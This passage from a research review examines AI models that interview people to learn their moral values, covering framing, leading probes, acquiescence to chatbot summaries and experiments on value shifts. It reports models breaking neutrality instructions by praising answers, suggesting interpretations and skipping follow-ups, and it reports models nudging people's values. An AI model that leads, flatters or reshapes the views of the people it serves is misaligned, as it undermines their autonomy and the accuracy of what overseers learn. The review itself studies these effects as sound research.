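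Claude also read the transcripts without seeing any answers or predictions, because knowing that a prediction was wrong may affect how an auditor judges the evidence. It found relevant material for about half of the questions, but the person had chosen the option this material supported only 35% of the time. The majority answer was right for 48% of the same questions. No human checked Claude's judgements, though a second model from a different company reached similar conclusions.

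A better predictor would have helped very little, because the interviews hadn't collected the information it needed. The ten main questions covered broad areas of psychology, and people spoke in general terms about their fears, their relationships and what they cared about.

This may explain why Park and colleagues got better results. Attitude surveys mostly cover the general views people express in interviews, while dilemmas require a choice between actions that may all fit those views. The bread interviews had another advantage because every question was about the same subject as the test. This explanation is still a guess, because the studies used different scores and baselines, and none repeated the bread experiment with a newer model.

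Su and colleagues recommend asking about situations that closely resemble the decisions to be predicted. Their fixed follow-ups already did this to some extent, by asking people about things like a forced compromise and a rule they had broken, but these didn't improve the predictions either. If asking about similar situations does help, the situations may have to be very similar, and preparing an assistant for many kinds of decision would then take a lot of work.

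### When a model plays the respondent

Since human participants are expensive, Li and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could take their place. For the bread interviews, they gave it moral outlooks such as utilitarianism or ethical egoism. One prompt read, "You subscribe to a Kantian code of ethics." They checked whether the methods that worked best with these simulated people also worked best with real ones. This was broadly true for articles and email addresses, but not for bread.

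A real respondent may excuse the starving father because of the consequences but condemn a vengeful thief because of his motive. A simulated Kantian is more likely to apply one theory to every case. An interviewer that quickly works out which theory was in the prompt will do well in the simulation, but that skill may not help it understand a person who has never chosen a theory.

This is a problem for later research, because much of it relies on simulated people. Language models played the film lovers in the tests of BED-LLM and the patients in the tests of ASIG. *TO-GATE* (2025), which trains a model to ask better questions and summarise the answers, uses conversations generated by GPT-4 and acknowledges that real ones could be "slightly different". For moral questions, the bread results suggest that the difference could be large enough to change which method performs best. Models newer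 than GPT-4 may play people better, but researchers would have to show this with real people's verdicts.

Simulations do seem useful for studying how the interviewer behaves. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) created simulated participants who differ in traits such as memory, talkativeness and willingness to share sensitive information. Each has 200 invented memories, six of them relevant to the interview. Five AI interviewers questioned the simulated participants about weight management, Asian American identity and the use of AI at work. The researchers then repeated the interviews with 450 real people.

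The researchers compared interviews with real and simulated participants on 12 measures, including how much relevant material the interviewer obtained and how many leading questions it asked. The average correlation was 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. Both groups complained that the interviewer kept repeating its questions. The researchers had made agreement more likely by matching the simulated participants' traits to what the real ones had reported about themselves.

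The correlations were lower for how comfortable people felt (0.60) and for their overall experience (0.67). Simulated participants who disliked a question tended to say so, and the interviewer moved on. Real people often kept quiet and complained in the survey afterwards.

Ivey and colleagues didn't test whether the transcripts could be used to predict anyone's verdicts, and their simulated participants weren't meant to represent particular people. A researcher could use simulated participants to catch an interviewer that repeats itself or asks leading questions, but would need real people to find out whether the interviewer had understood their values.

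### A month of ordinary conversation

Yun and colleagues tested whether a model could learn people's values without interviewing them. For about a month, 20 people in their twenties chatted with a bot called Day, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers instructed it to talk like a good friend and didn't mention values in its instructions. Participants sent it 159 messages on average, about their work, families, hobbies and worries. A model then read each person's chats and filled in the PVQ-RR on their behalf, and the researchers compared its answers with the person's own.

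The model's scores for the 19 values agreed moderately with people's own scores, with a correlation of about 0.58. On the six-point scale, 30.1% of the model's answers matched the participant's exactly and 63.6% were within one point. Being within one point is a loose test, because a program that always answered 4 would pass it for everyone who chose 3, 4 or 5.

The model also systematically overestimated how much people valued self-direction (the freedom to think and act for themselves) and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Yun and colleagues suspect that this bias came from its training data. An assistant with this bias would keep encouraging someone like the Christian participant in the conversation about abortion to rely on her own judgement when she wanted guidance from the Bible.

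The model made some errors because a topic never came up. One participant rated his country's security 5 out of 6, but the model predicted 2 because he had never talked about it. Other errors came from reading too much into a detail. Another participant rated being wealthy 5, but the model predicted 2, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. An interviewer could have avoided both mistakes by asking a direct question.

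The questionnaire isn't a perfect standard either. After seeing the model's answers, one woman realised that she had misread some of the questions. Another said that Koreans like her tend to choose the middle of a scale. When participants compared two charts of their values without knowing which was which, 15 of the 20 chose the one based on their own answers and five chose the model's.

By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. Their opinion of AI after the demonstration is only indirect evidence of how well the model had understood them. The participants had also read the model's explanations for its answers, and some changed their minds about their own answers as a result.

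### Accuracy, recognition and reasons

A model can be said to understand someone's values if it predicts her verdicts, if she recognises herself in its description, or if it gives the real reasons for her verdicts. These often occur together, but each can be true without the others.

Suppose a respondent excuses a father who steals for his starving child because she went hungry herself when she was young. She doesn't realise this, and thinks of her verdict as a matter of principle. She still condemns theft when the child has only missed lunch. In the held-out cases, the thieves with starving children all happen to steal from rich shopkeepers, and the thieves she condemns all steal from poor ones. Three models then describe her:

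| Description | Predicts her verdicts | She recognises herself | Gives her real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She resents the rich, so she lets people steal from them." | Yes | No | No |
| "She is compassionate and judges each situation on its merits." | No | Yes | No |
| "She went hungry as a child, so she sides with any hungry child." | No | No | Yes |

The description about resentment fits every verdict in the test, but only by accident. The one about compassion is flattering, but it would suit almost anyone, so it can't be used to predict her verdicts. The one about her childhood correctly identifies the source of her sympathy but exaggerates its extent, so it wrongly predicts that she would excuse a theft over a missed lunch.

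The month of chats produced similar mismatches. One participant thought the model's answer about power over other people sounded like him, but the model had rated this value at 5 and he had rated it at 2. The man who had never mentioned his country's security read the model's explanation that he didn't really think about it. "Wait, this one is really true," he said, although he had rated the value at 5 himself. He recognised himself in the description only after the explanation had made him doubt his earlier answer.

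It is also easy to overestimate how well people recognize themselves in a model's answers without a baseline. Yun and colleagues had a model answer questions such as what responsibility the wealthy have to society in each participant's place, and participants rated how much each answer was like them, from 1 to 6. Answers based on a month of the participant's chats averaged between 4.8 and 5. Answers based on randomly chosen values still averaged about 3.5, partly because they were agreeable and general. Answers based only on the participant's questionnaire scores did nearly as well as those based on chats.

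Accurate predictions can also mislead, because a wrong description may happen to fit the held-out cases. The description about resentment would fail on one more case, in which the baker is poor but has bread to spare. It predicts that the woman would condemn the father for taking a loaf from him.

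## Where the interviewer's framing enters and how to limit it

An interviewer can go wrong as early as the first question, because it already suggests what is at issue. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how the interviewer asks a question, while the facts stay the same. Interviewers also influence answers in ways that don't quite fit this definition, such as by never raising a subject or by proposing an answthat a polite person will accept.

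### The choice of topic

People mostly talk about what the conversation brings to mind. The students in Bond and colleagues' study thought of fewer than half of the objectives they later recognised as their own. If a model asks ten questions about fairness and none about loyalty, a predictor may mistake the respondent's silence about loyalty for indifference. Yun and colleagues' model made this mistake with the man who had never mentioned his country's security.

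A model's own leanings might affect which topics it neglects. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between two options in each of 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit advice forums. GPT-4o had already named the main value behind each option, such as fulfilment for moving to a city and stability for staying in a small town. All three models tended to favour values of "Exploration & Growth" over those of "Benevolence & Connection". About 92.5% of their choices stayed the same when the researchers reversed the order of the options, so the pattern isn't just an effect of option order.

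The experiment tested the choices models make, not the questions they ask, so it is only an inference that a model with this leaning would ask more about a respondent's ambitions than about her duties to her family. The bias that Yun and colleagues found towards self-direction and away from tradition gives the inference some support. But a model can also follow instructions to ask about things it would not have chosen itself. Chen and colleagues' scores compare the values with one another, not with what people would have chosen, so they don't show that the models give less weight to connection than people do.

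One way to limit the interviewer's framing is to let respondents say what matters to them before the model raises any topics, and then go through a fixed list of broad areas, such as Schwartz's 19 values. Using the list earlier would suggest answers to respondents.

### Wording and what it takes for granted

In the best-known demonstration of a framing effect, in 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read about the people who would be saved, and the other about the people who would die.

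| | Certain programme | Risky programme | Chose the certain one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Second group | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 do | 22% |

The two certain programmes have the same result, since 200 of the 600 people live and 400 die. The two risky programmes also have the same result as each other. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people avoid risks when they think about gains and accept them when they think about losses. The psychologist David Mandel has objected that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, in which case the two groups weren't judging the same facts. An interviewer can guard against both problems by stating the whole outcome, that exactly 200 people live and 400 die.

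Questions about values often take something for granted. A respondent who hears "Why is it wrong to steal from a small shop?" has to contradict the interviewer to say that it isn't always wrong. Single words can also imply a judgment. "Stealing" a loaf sounds like a crime, while "rescuing" food from a supermarket bin sounds like a good deed. The interviewer can ask more neutrally by describing the action, such as taking a loaf without paying, and asking whether it is acceptable or not.

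### The order of the cases

In a study published in 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order of moral cases affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as those of other academics and people outside universities. People who first judged whether it was acceptable to push a man in front of a trolley were more likely to rate pushing him and diverting the trolley as equally good or bad.

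The order also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. An interviewer that asks for a rule after a series of cases may therefore get one that partly reflects the series.

In a second study, from 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case or other ways of describing it. This didn't reduce the effects of order or wording. Philosophers who said they were experts on the issue, or that they already had a stable opinion about it, were just as susceptible. Telling respondents to think carefully is therefore unlikely to be enough.

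The interviewer can put unrelated cases in a random order, so that no single order influences everybody. It can also randomise which half of a matched pair comes first. It can't randomise everything, because a follow-up case has to come after the answer it's based on.

### Invented details and options

When a model invents a case, it has to specify who the people are, and those details can affect the verdict even if nobody meant to test them. For example, mentioning children greatly changed people's ratings of someone who pays off debts first. If the model made every thief a parent, respondents might seem forgiving about theft when they were only sympathetic to parents.

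A program could randomly choose incidental details, such as the thief's age and whether he has children, and give them to the model before it writes the case. Researchers could then see whether these details affected the group's verdicts, as in a factorial survey.

The options also need care, since a forced choice can hide what the respondent would prefer. Asking what she would do before offering any options shows which ones she comes up with on her own.

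### Probes that suggest or approve

Interviewers use probes to find out what a respondent means, but if a probe contains an answer, she may repeat it even when it isn't what she means. Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested this with human interviewers in *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*. They were trying out a questionnaire on health and cultural values to learn how people understood its questions.

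In one question, the researchers asked respondents how important it is that people are judged by their own actions and not by those of their relatives. They then randomly assigned each respondent a leading or an open probe. The leading probe asked whether they had thought primarily about the judgements of strangers, and the open one asked who they had pictured doing the judging. The researchers deliberately chose unlikely interpretations for the leading probes. They analysed 67 interviews, 41 with leading probes and 26 with open ones.

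| Average share of probes on which the respondent | Leading probes | Open probes |
|---|---|---|
| Gave only the unlikely interpretation | 38.6% | 9.6% |
| Gave it together with another | 6.6% | 13.2% |
| Gave a different interpretation | 13.3% | 74.1% |
| Just said no | 41.6% | Not applicable |

Respondents accepted the unlikely interpretation, at least in part, on 45.2% of the leading probes. Those who got open probes raised it themselves on 22.8%. Some of the gap may reflect thoughts respondents really had, because recognising a thought is easier than recalling it. But the probes came so soon after the questions that forgetting is a poor explanation for most of the gap. Conrad and colleagues conclude that leading probes encourage people to agree.

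The effect was stronger among people with less education. With leading probes, respondents without a bachelor's degree accepted the interpretation 53% of the time, compared with 31% of the time for those with one. With open probes, the figures were 21% and 26%. Leading questions could therefore distort some groups' views more than others', which would be a serious fault in a public consultation.

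When the participant in the bread study objected to damage that nobody had mentioned, a good follow-up question would have been "What did you picture happening?" rather than "Did you picture a broken window?"

Praise is a subtler problem. In an earlier pilot study, Wuttke and colleagues compared five interviews by GPT-4 Turbo with six by students, all about politics and democracy. The instructions said not to judge whether answers were right or wrong, but the model sometimes did so anyway, for example by calling a respondent's definition of politics "quite insightful". The model was responsible for 67% of the violations of this rule, and the students for 75% of the cases in which an interviewer suggested an answer. There were too few interviews to conclude much about models and people in general, but the study does show that telling an interviewer to be neutral doesn't ensure that it will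 be.

An interviewer also influences the transcript by choosing what to follow up. Suppose someone says she lied to a friend because the truth would have hurt him and he couldn't have changed anything. If the model asks only about the hurt, the transcript will have several lines on compassion and only half a sentence on whether the truth would have helped. The model could instead list the reasons in each answer and ask about all of them, or let the respondent say which matters most.

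### The summary offered for approval

At the end of an interview, the model often sums up what it has learned and asks whether the summary is right, which encourages people to agree even if the summary is inaccurate.

The largest test of this comes from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,800 people in the United States to three versions of a survey about the country's most important problem, the state of the economy, their preferred news source and, if they had jobs, their occupation. One group took an ordinary survey without follow-up questions. In the second, a chatbot sorted people's written answers into categories and asked them to confirm its choice. In the third, the chatbot could ask one follow-up per question to get people to elaborate on their answer or make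 it more relevant.

For the second group, the researchers also had three people sort a sample of 100 answers to each question. The table shows how often respondents and these coders agreed with the category the chatbot assigned.

| What the chatbot categorised | Respondents agreed | Human coders agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem | 96% | 80% |
| Whether the economy is good or bad | 96% | 91% |
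| Reason for that view | 96% | 67% |
| Preferred news source | 93% | 61% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% |

The gap was widest for news sources and for the reasons behind people's views of the economy. A value interview is also mostly about reasons. If the coders were right, the chatbot chose the wrong category for about 33 of every 100 reasons it categorised, and respondents objected to only four. Respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while the coders used it for 10% to 40% of answers, depending on the question.

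Barari and colleagues attribute the gap to acquiescence, but that may not explain all of it. Respondents know what they meant by a short answer, while a coder has only the words, so someone who writes "prices" may confirm the category "inflation" because she was thinking of inflation. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show some respondents a deliberately wrong category and count how many accept it. Conrad and colleagues' experiment comes closer to this test because it used interpretations meant to be unlikely, and its results suggest that acquiescence explains a large part of the gap.

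The errors did less damage to the overall results. Category frequencies in the second group correlated strongly (0.75 to 0.88) with those from the other versions of the survey. People who rejected the chatbot's category often picked a similar one. So group totals may be roughly right even when many people have confirmed a category that doesn't quite fit them. A personal assistant can't rely on errors cancelling out like this.

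The interviews in July 2024 used a model descended from GPT-3. A newer model would probably choose better categories, leaving respondents with fewer mistakes to catch, but there is no reason to think respondents would catch a larger share of the mistakes that remained.

The third group answered open follow-up questions instead, in their own words. Their answers about the country's main problem and the economy became more specific and contained more explanation. These benefits had small drawbacks. The conversations took about six minutes on average, compared with three for the ordinary survey, and the first follow-up raised the dropout rate by two to three percentage points. People who finished were less satisfied, by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

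Barari and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no question with a list of categories in which the chatbot's choice is the default. This makes a mistake easier to correct, but the default still suggests an answer. A randomly ordered list with no default would put less pressure on the respondent. To summarize someone's values, the interviewer could show two or three different summaries and ask which is closest and what is wrong with it. Asking what is wrong assumes that there is something to correct, so people can point it out without being impolite.

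Even restating an answer can change it. In an example from Wuttke and colleagues' paper, a respondent praises Western democracy for being less corrupt than other countries and mentions an election in Russia. The interviewer restates the point about corruption but adds a contrast with "less transparent elections elsewhere". The respondent may well have agreed, but the model introduced the idea of transparency. If it later appeared in a summary, it would look like one of the respondent's concerns.

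### Who seems to be asking

People also adjust their answers to their audience. In a British survey of workers in 2024, 14% of those who answered face to face reported being dissatisfied with their jobs, compared with 23% of those who answered online (The Irish Times, *Would you tell an AI interviewer what you really think?*, 2026).

These were separate samples, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. *Skills and Employment Survey 2024* (Butt, Jessop and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,824 interviews, completed by interviewers who visited randomly chosen addresses, with answers to the same questions from 1,892 members of an existing panel, nearly all of them online. Most of the differences in answers remained after the researchers adjusted for who had taken part. On 81% of the questions where they thought people might want to make a good impression, the online group gave fewer positive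 or socially desirable answers, and on 63% the difference was statistically significant. Without random assignment, this doesn't prove that the interviewer's presence caused the difference, but it is what one would expect if it did.

It isn't obvious whether people will treat an AI interviewer like a web form or like a person. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research in which people were more open about sensitive subjects with automated surveys than with human interviewers. But it also cites a study by Rhim and colleagues (2022) in which a more conversational chatbot got people to reveal more about themselves and also slightly increased their tendency to give socially desirable answers. Most of the review's authors work for an AI-interviewing company, which is a reason for caution about its favourable conclusions, though the increase in socially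 desirable answers isn't one of them.

A friendly interviewer may collect more personal stories but less honest verdicts. Researchers can limit this by holding the conversation in a chat and collecting the verdicts on a plain form, with no reply from the chatbot. Respondents should also know which organisation is asking and who will read their answers, because otherwise they will guess, and their guesses will differ.

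### One respondent, two openings

These influences are worse in an adaptive interview, because each answer helps determine the next question. In an invented example, a woman's father has dementia, and when he asks where his late wife is, the woman tells him his wife has gone to the shops. She has never put her view into words, but she thinks people should hear the truth if they can do something with it, and may be spared it if it would only hurt them. The example assumes that nothing in the interview changes her view.

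| | First opening | Second opening |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "When may honesty give way?" | "When is it right to shield someone from the truth?" |
| What it takes for granted | Honesty is the rule and exceptions need an excuse | Hiding the truth can be right, and doing so protects someone |
| Her answer | "Hardly ever. I lie to my father about my mother, but that's because he's ill." | "When it would only hurt them. I do it for my father." |
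| The model's interpretation | Honesty comes first, with rare exceptions for illness | Sparing people pain comes first |
| Next cases | Lying to win a contract; hiding a fault in a car from its buyer; telling a friend that her hopeless business plan is sound | Not telling a widow that her husband died in pain; not telling a child that the dog suffered; not telling a host that the dinner was awful |
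| Her verdicts | All wrong | All acceptable |
| The summary | She values honesty and makes an exception only for people who are ill | She values protecting people from painful truths |

All of her verdicts are sincere and follow from the same view, that whether to tell someone the truth depends on whether they could use it to make a better decision. The client, the buyer and the friend could, but the widow, the child and the host could not. Each summary fits everything in its transcript, but each interview tested only half of her view.

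The summaries lead to opposite predictions about new cases. Suppose a doctor learns that a nervous but clear-headed patient, who feels well, will probably die within a year, and the family wants to keep this from him. Under the second summary, she would let the doctor keep quiet, but she thinks the patient should know because he can decide how to spend the year. Now suppose a healthy old man asks how his brother died many years ago, and the brother died slowly and alone. Under the first summary, she would insist on telling him, but she would actually spare him the truth.

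If the interview had ten fixed questions, a slanted first question would directly affect one answer and might influence a few others. In an adaptive interview, it can also determine what the other nine questions are about. Choosing questions by expected information gain doesn't solve this, because if the model's hypotheses after the first answer are all about how much pain justifies a lie, the most informative question will be about pain.

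Surprising answers should correct the misreading, but only if the interviewer follows them up. In Wuttke and colleagues' pilot, GPT-4 Turbo accounted for 88% of the violations of the instruction to ask about surprising, unexpected or unclear answers. An interviewer could make surprising answers more likely by regularly inventing a case where its current interpretation, if mistaken, would predict the wrong answer. In the second interview, that might be the friend with the hopeless business plan. The truth would hurt the friend, so the model would predict that the respondent would hide it, and the respondent's refusal to do so would show that the model's interpretation was missing something.

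Starting with a case would also help. The interviewer could describe a man with dementia who asks where his late wife is, then ask what his daughter should tell him and why. This still draws attention to one kind of situation, but it lets the respondent decide whether the case is about honesty or protection.

### What the countermeasures can and can't do

A fixed interview guide, like the one in *Can AI interview?*, makes answers easier to compare, but any slant in the guide affects all respondents. If 500 people answer "When may honesty give way?", the result may be very precise and still exaggerate how firmly they believe in honesty.

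Mirrored wording deals with this by giving each opening to half of the respondents. Researchers can compare the halves to measure the effect of the wording, and report a range if the results differ. Averaging the two results reduces the influence of either wording, but may not recover what people would have said without either. Randomizing the order works the same way. Both methods suit public consultations much better than personal assistants, because each person still gets only one opening and one order. An assistant could ask the same person both versions weeks apart. Contradictory answers would show that her view was unsettled or that the wording mattered, but consistent answers might only mean that she remembered what she had said.

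Using several interviewer models protects against the quirks of any one of them, but not against leanings they share. Chen and colleagues' three models came from different companies but had the same preference for growth over connection. Agreement between models could therefore give researchers false confidence. It would be safer to vary the source of the questions as well, for instance by having people with different moral views write some of them.

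Letting respondents reject a question takes almost no effort. The woman in the honesty example could reply that neither honesty nor protection is the point. But few people may do so. Barari and colleagues' respondents rarely chose "none of the above", and Ivey and colleagues found that real people often kept quiet about questions they disliked. A visible option such as "this question doesn't fit my view" would probably help more than a general invitation to object at the start. The system also has to act on the objection, which the chatbot in the abortion conversation failed to do.

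Summaries can quote the respondent's own words beside each claim, and a program can check that the quotations appear in the transcript. On the "Religious Adherence" card, this would have revealed that the participant never spoke of "loyalty" or "blessing". The quotations would also give respondents something definite to check. But they don't show what the interviewer failed to ask, and both summaries in the honesty example would pass the check. Quotations work better if the model must also list anything the respondent said that doesn't fit the summary.

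For an individual, the most useful measures are those that can expose a mistake during the interview, such as open probes, cases chosen to challenge the current interpretation, and an easy way to object. Randomisation is more useful for finding out how large the framing problem is.

### How to test an interviewer for framing

Researchers could test the two openings on real people as follows:

1. They randomly assign each participant to one of the openings. The model, its other instructions and the time limit are the same for both groups.
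2. The interviewer adapts freely after the opening, so that the test includes any compounding.
3. Everyone then judges the same held-out cases on a plain form, in random order. The wording of the cases avoids terms like "honesty" and "shield".
4. A predictor estimates each person's verdicts from the transcript, without being told which opening the person had.
5. The researchers compare the two groups' verdicts, and then compare the predictions.

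If the predictions differ but the verdicts don't, the opening has distorted the description without changing what people think, as in the honesty example. If the verdicts differ, the opening has changed people's judgements, at least for the moment. A third group that judged the cases without an interview would show whether one opening or both had changed people's judgements. Experiments on conversations with AI models have also begun to test this question.

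Such a test needs many participants. Suppose 50% of one group think the doctor may keep quiet, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 60% in the other. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80% power), the number of people needed in each group is about:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.25 + 0.24)}{0.01} \approx 384$$

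Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares, 1.96 comes from the significance threshold, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. Slightly different versions of the formula give up to 388, so 390 per group is a sensible target. Detecting a shift of five points instead of ten would require about four times as many people.

Asking each person about several cases reduces the number of people needed, though not in proportion, because one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other. If everyone judged ten cases, the verdicts had a correlation of 0.2, and the opening shifted every case by ten points, about 110 people per group would be enough. But an opening may make people stricter about some cases and more lenient about others, and averaging would cancel out these shifts. The researchers should therefore decide beforehand which cases they expect to move, and in which direction.

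Researchers who compare two openings should also ask people who abandon the interview to judge the cases anyway. If one opening leads more people to quit than the other, the groups who finish may differ for reasons unrelated to their answers.

Finding no significant difference wouldn't prove that the opening had no effect. Even with 390 people in each group and identical results on a case, the true difference could be as large as about seven percentage points in either direction. The bread study found no shift in people's final answers, but that is even weaker evidence of no effect. With about 30 people per group, it could reliably detect a change from 50% on any single case only if the new figure was above 80%.

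## Experiments on whether talking with a model changes stated values

A system can make people easier to predict by changing them, which machine-learning researchers call auto-induced distributional shift. Li and colleagues checked for this in their 2023 study because it might have accounted for part of the improvement in GPT-4's predictions. For each held-out case, they compared the share of interviewed participants who answered yes with the share among participants who had written a paragraph instead. The shares were generally close, and Li and colleagues concluded that the interviews hadn't influenced people's preferences.

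For the bread cases, they were comparing 91 interviewed people with 30 writers. When about half of each group answers yes, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a gap that arises by chance) is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{91} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.105$$

That is more than 10 percentage points on every case. Even if the two groups gave identical answers to a case, the true difference could be about 21 points in either direction. A shift on only one or two cases could easily have gone unnoticed, though a general move towards leniency would have been easier to spot because it would have shown up in many cases at once.

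Opposite shifts can also cancel out. Suppose that after the interview 15 of the 91 people stop excusing a particular theft and another 15 start to excuse it. About a third of the group has changed its mind, but the share who excuse the theft stays the same. Nobody judged the cases before the interview, so the study couldn't detect this. The writers may have changed their minds too, since they spent five minutes explaining when theft is acceptable. The check therefore compares two kinds of reflection and doesn't show what people would have said without either.

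### A model that recommends nothing

In September 2026, Rahman and colleagues reported an experiment that measured each person's values before a conversation, straight after it and one task later. The participants, 200 adults in the United States, completed three rounds. In each round they read a real dilemma from an online advice forum, wrote advice, and rated how similar they were to 19 of the people described in the PVQ-RR, one for each of Schwartz's values. One dilemma concerned a better-paid job in another city, when the writer's partner liked their current city. In another dilemma, a young man planned to move out although he provided most of the care for a sibling with a learning disability.

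In the second round, the researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups of 50. Three groups discussed the dilemma with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash before they wrote their advice. The researchers described the model as a "thinking partner" in its instructions, named no values, and told it not to recommend anything or settle the matter. Every conversation opened with the same request for the main things to consider, and participants could move on after five messages or ten minutes. The control group read a fixed AI-generated text of about 350 words in the same chat window. Nobody used AI in the first or third round.

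The main outcome was how much weight people gave to personal focus compared with social focus. The researchers first subtracted each person's average rating, because someone who rates everything 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates everything 3. They then calculated:

$$\text{shift} = (m_2 - m_1) - (c_2 - c_1)$$

Here $m$ is the average score of people who talked with a particular model, $c$ is the control group's average, and the numbers refer to the rounds. Any change common to both groups, such as one caused by answering a values questionnaire twice, cancels out.

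All three models moved people towards personal focus, by 0.43 points on the six-point scale for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. The effect sizes ($d$) were 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37, where 1 is one standard deviation of the first-round scores. Most of the shift came from self-enhancement (values such as achievement and power), which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the control group. Ratings of self-transcendence, which covers caring about others, barely changed, but they fell relative to other ratings because those rose.

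By the third round, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. About a third of this narrowing happened because the control group also kept moving towards personal focus. People who had talked with a model were still, on average, a little more focused on personal interests than when they started, but no more so than people who had only read a text.

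One difference appeared only in the third round. People vary in how sharply they separate their high-ranked values from their low-ranked ones. This variation had narrowed among those who had talked with a model, compared with the control group, but their rankings hadn't become more alike. The result needs replication, since part of the difference arose because variation increased in the control group.

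Participants' opinions of the model did not reliably predict how far they shifted. Their ratings of its trustworthiness, likeability, intelligence and other qualities together explained 7.5% of the variation, which was no more than chance could produce. The analysis included 150 people, so a modest link is still possible. But the result suggests that an interviewer can affect respondents' answers even when they find it impartial, as most did in Wuttke and colleagues' migration study.

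### What the control group rules out

Both groups saw AI-written text about the same dilemma, under the same "thinking partner" label, before giving advice and answering the questionnaire. So reading AI-written text, or thinking about a dilemma before rating one's values, can't alone explain why people who had a conversation shifted more.

The result could have several other causes. People who talked with a model spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on the second round and wrote out their own thoughts. They could also encounter new considerations, while the control text only restated those already in the dilemma. The design doesn't separate these effects. The second round also had no group without AI, so the study can't measure the effect of reading the fixed text.

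Rahman and colleagues suggest that the shifts share a direction because the models themselves lean that way, since earlier research found that commercial models tend to express the values of Western, educated and wealthy populations. This would fit Chen and colleagues' finding that three models favoured growth over connection. But the link between the models' leaning and the shifts remains untested. Participants reused words and ideas from their own conversation in their advice, but the amount they reused didn't explain how much their values changed.

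Participants used the model as a thinking partner, asking it what was worth weighing, and it told them. An interviewer instead asks respondents for their own considerations, which should leave less room for influence. This difference shrinks when the interviewer invents cases, because a case about a thief who means to repay the baker introduces the idea of repayment whether or not the respondent had thought of it.

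The questionnaire asked about general priorities, and the researchers didn't score which option people recommended in their advice. The conversations may therefore have made achievement seem more important for a few minutes without changing any recommendations. The researchers also chose dilemmas that set personal interests against social ones, so they were measuring the priorities that the conversations were most likely to affect. An interview about stealing bread might affect different values, or none.

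### Models that take a side

Other experiments gave the model a position to promote. One of the earliest, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant configured to argue either that it is good or that it is bad. The assistant's position affected the opinions people expressed in their posts, as judged by 500 independent readers, and in a survey afterwards.

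Rahman and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which a biased writing assistant changed people's attitudes more than the same suggestions did as fixed text. Warning people about the bias didn't help. The back-and-forth itself may therefore influence people, although writing a sentence that a machine has suggested is a more direct form of influence than answering a question.

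Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, set up one version of GPT-4o to reason from rules, as deontologists do, and another to reason from consequences, as utilitarians do. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the models before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone once more. Participants averaged about 49 exchanges with the model, far more than in a five-minute interview.

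The researchers scored rule-based and consequence-based thinking separately, using a technique called process dissociation. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act brings a greater benefit, so the two theories disagree. In the other ten the benefit is too small, and both theories reject the act. If $r_1$ is the share of acts a person rejects when the benefit is large, and $r_2$ the share when it is small, the scores are:

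$$U = r_2 - r_1 \qquad D = \frac{r_1}{1 - U}$$

The utilitarian score, $U$, is high when the size of the benefit strongly affects the person's verdicts. The deontological score, $D$, measures how often the person rejects harm when the benefit doesn't determine the verdict. Someone who rejects half of the acts with large benefits and 90% of the others has a $U$ of 0.4 and a $D$ of about 0.83.

Each model raised the score that matched its theory and left the other roughly unchanged. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological scores and 0.98 in utilitarian scores. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The first experiment had no control group that didn't talk with a model, but judging the dilemmas again can't explain why the two groups moved apart.

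A second experiment, with 274 people, added a group that judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with that group, people who talked with the rule-based model scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontology and 0.75 lower on utilitarianism. The consequence-based model raised utilitarian scores by 0.67 standard deviations and had no significant effect on deontological ones.

Participants in the second experiment also rated 11 possible policies, including mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia. The researchers estimate that the rule-based model, by raising deontological scores, made people less willing to vote for each of the 11. They found no such effect for the consequence-based model. The estimate depends on a statistical model of how moral scores influence policy views, so it is weaker evidence than a direct difference in support between the groups. It still suggests that influence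 on one set of cases may spread to others.

### Five minutes about a minor wrong

A much shorter conversation can also change a verdict if the model argues for the change. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. The acts were mostly minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. After each rating, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the act again.

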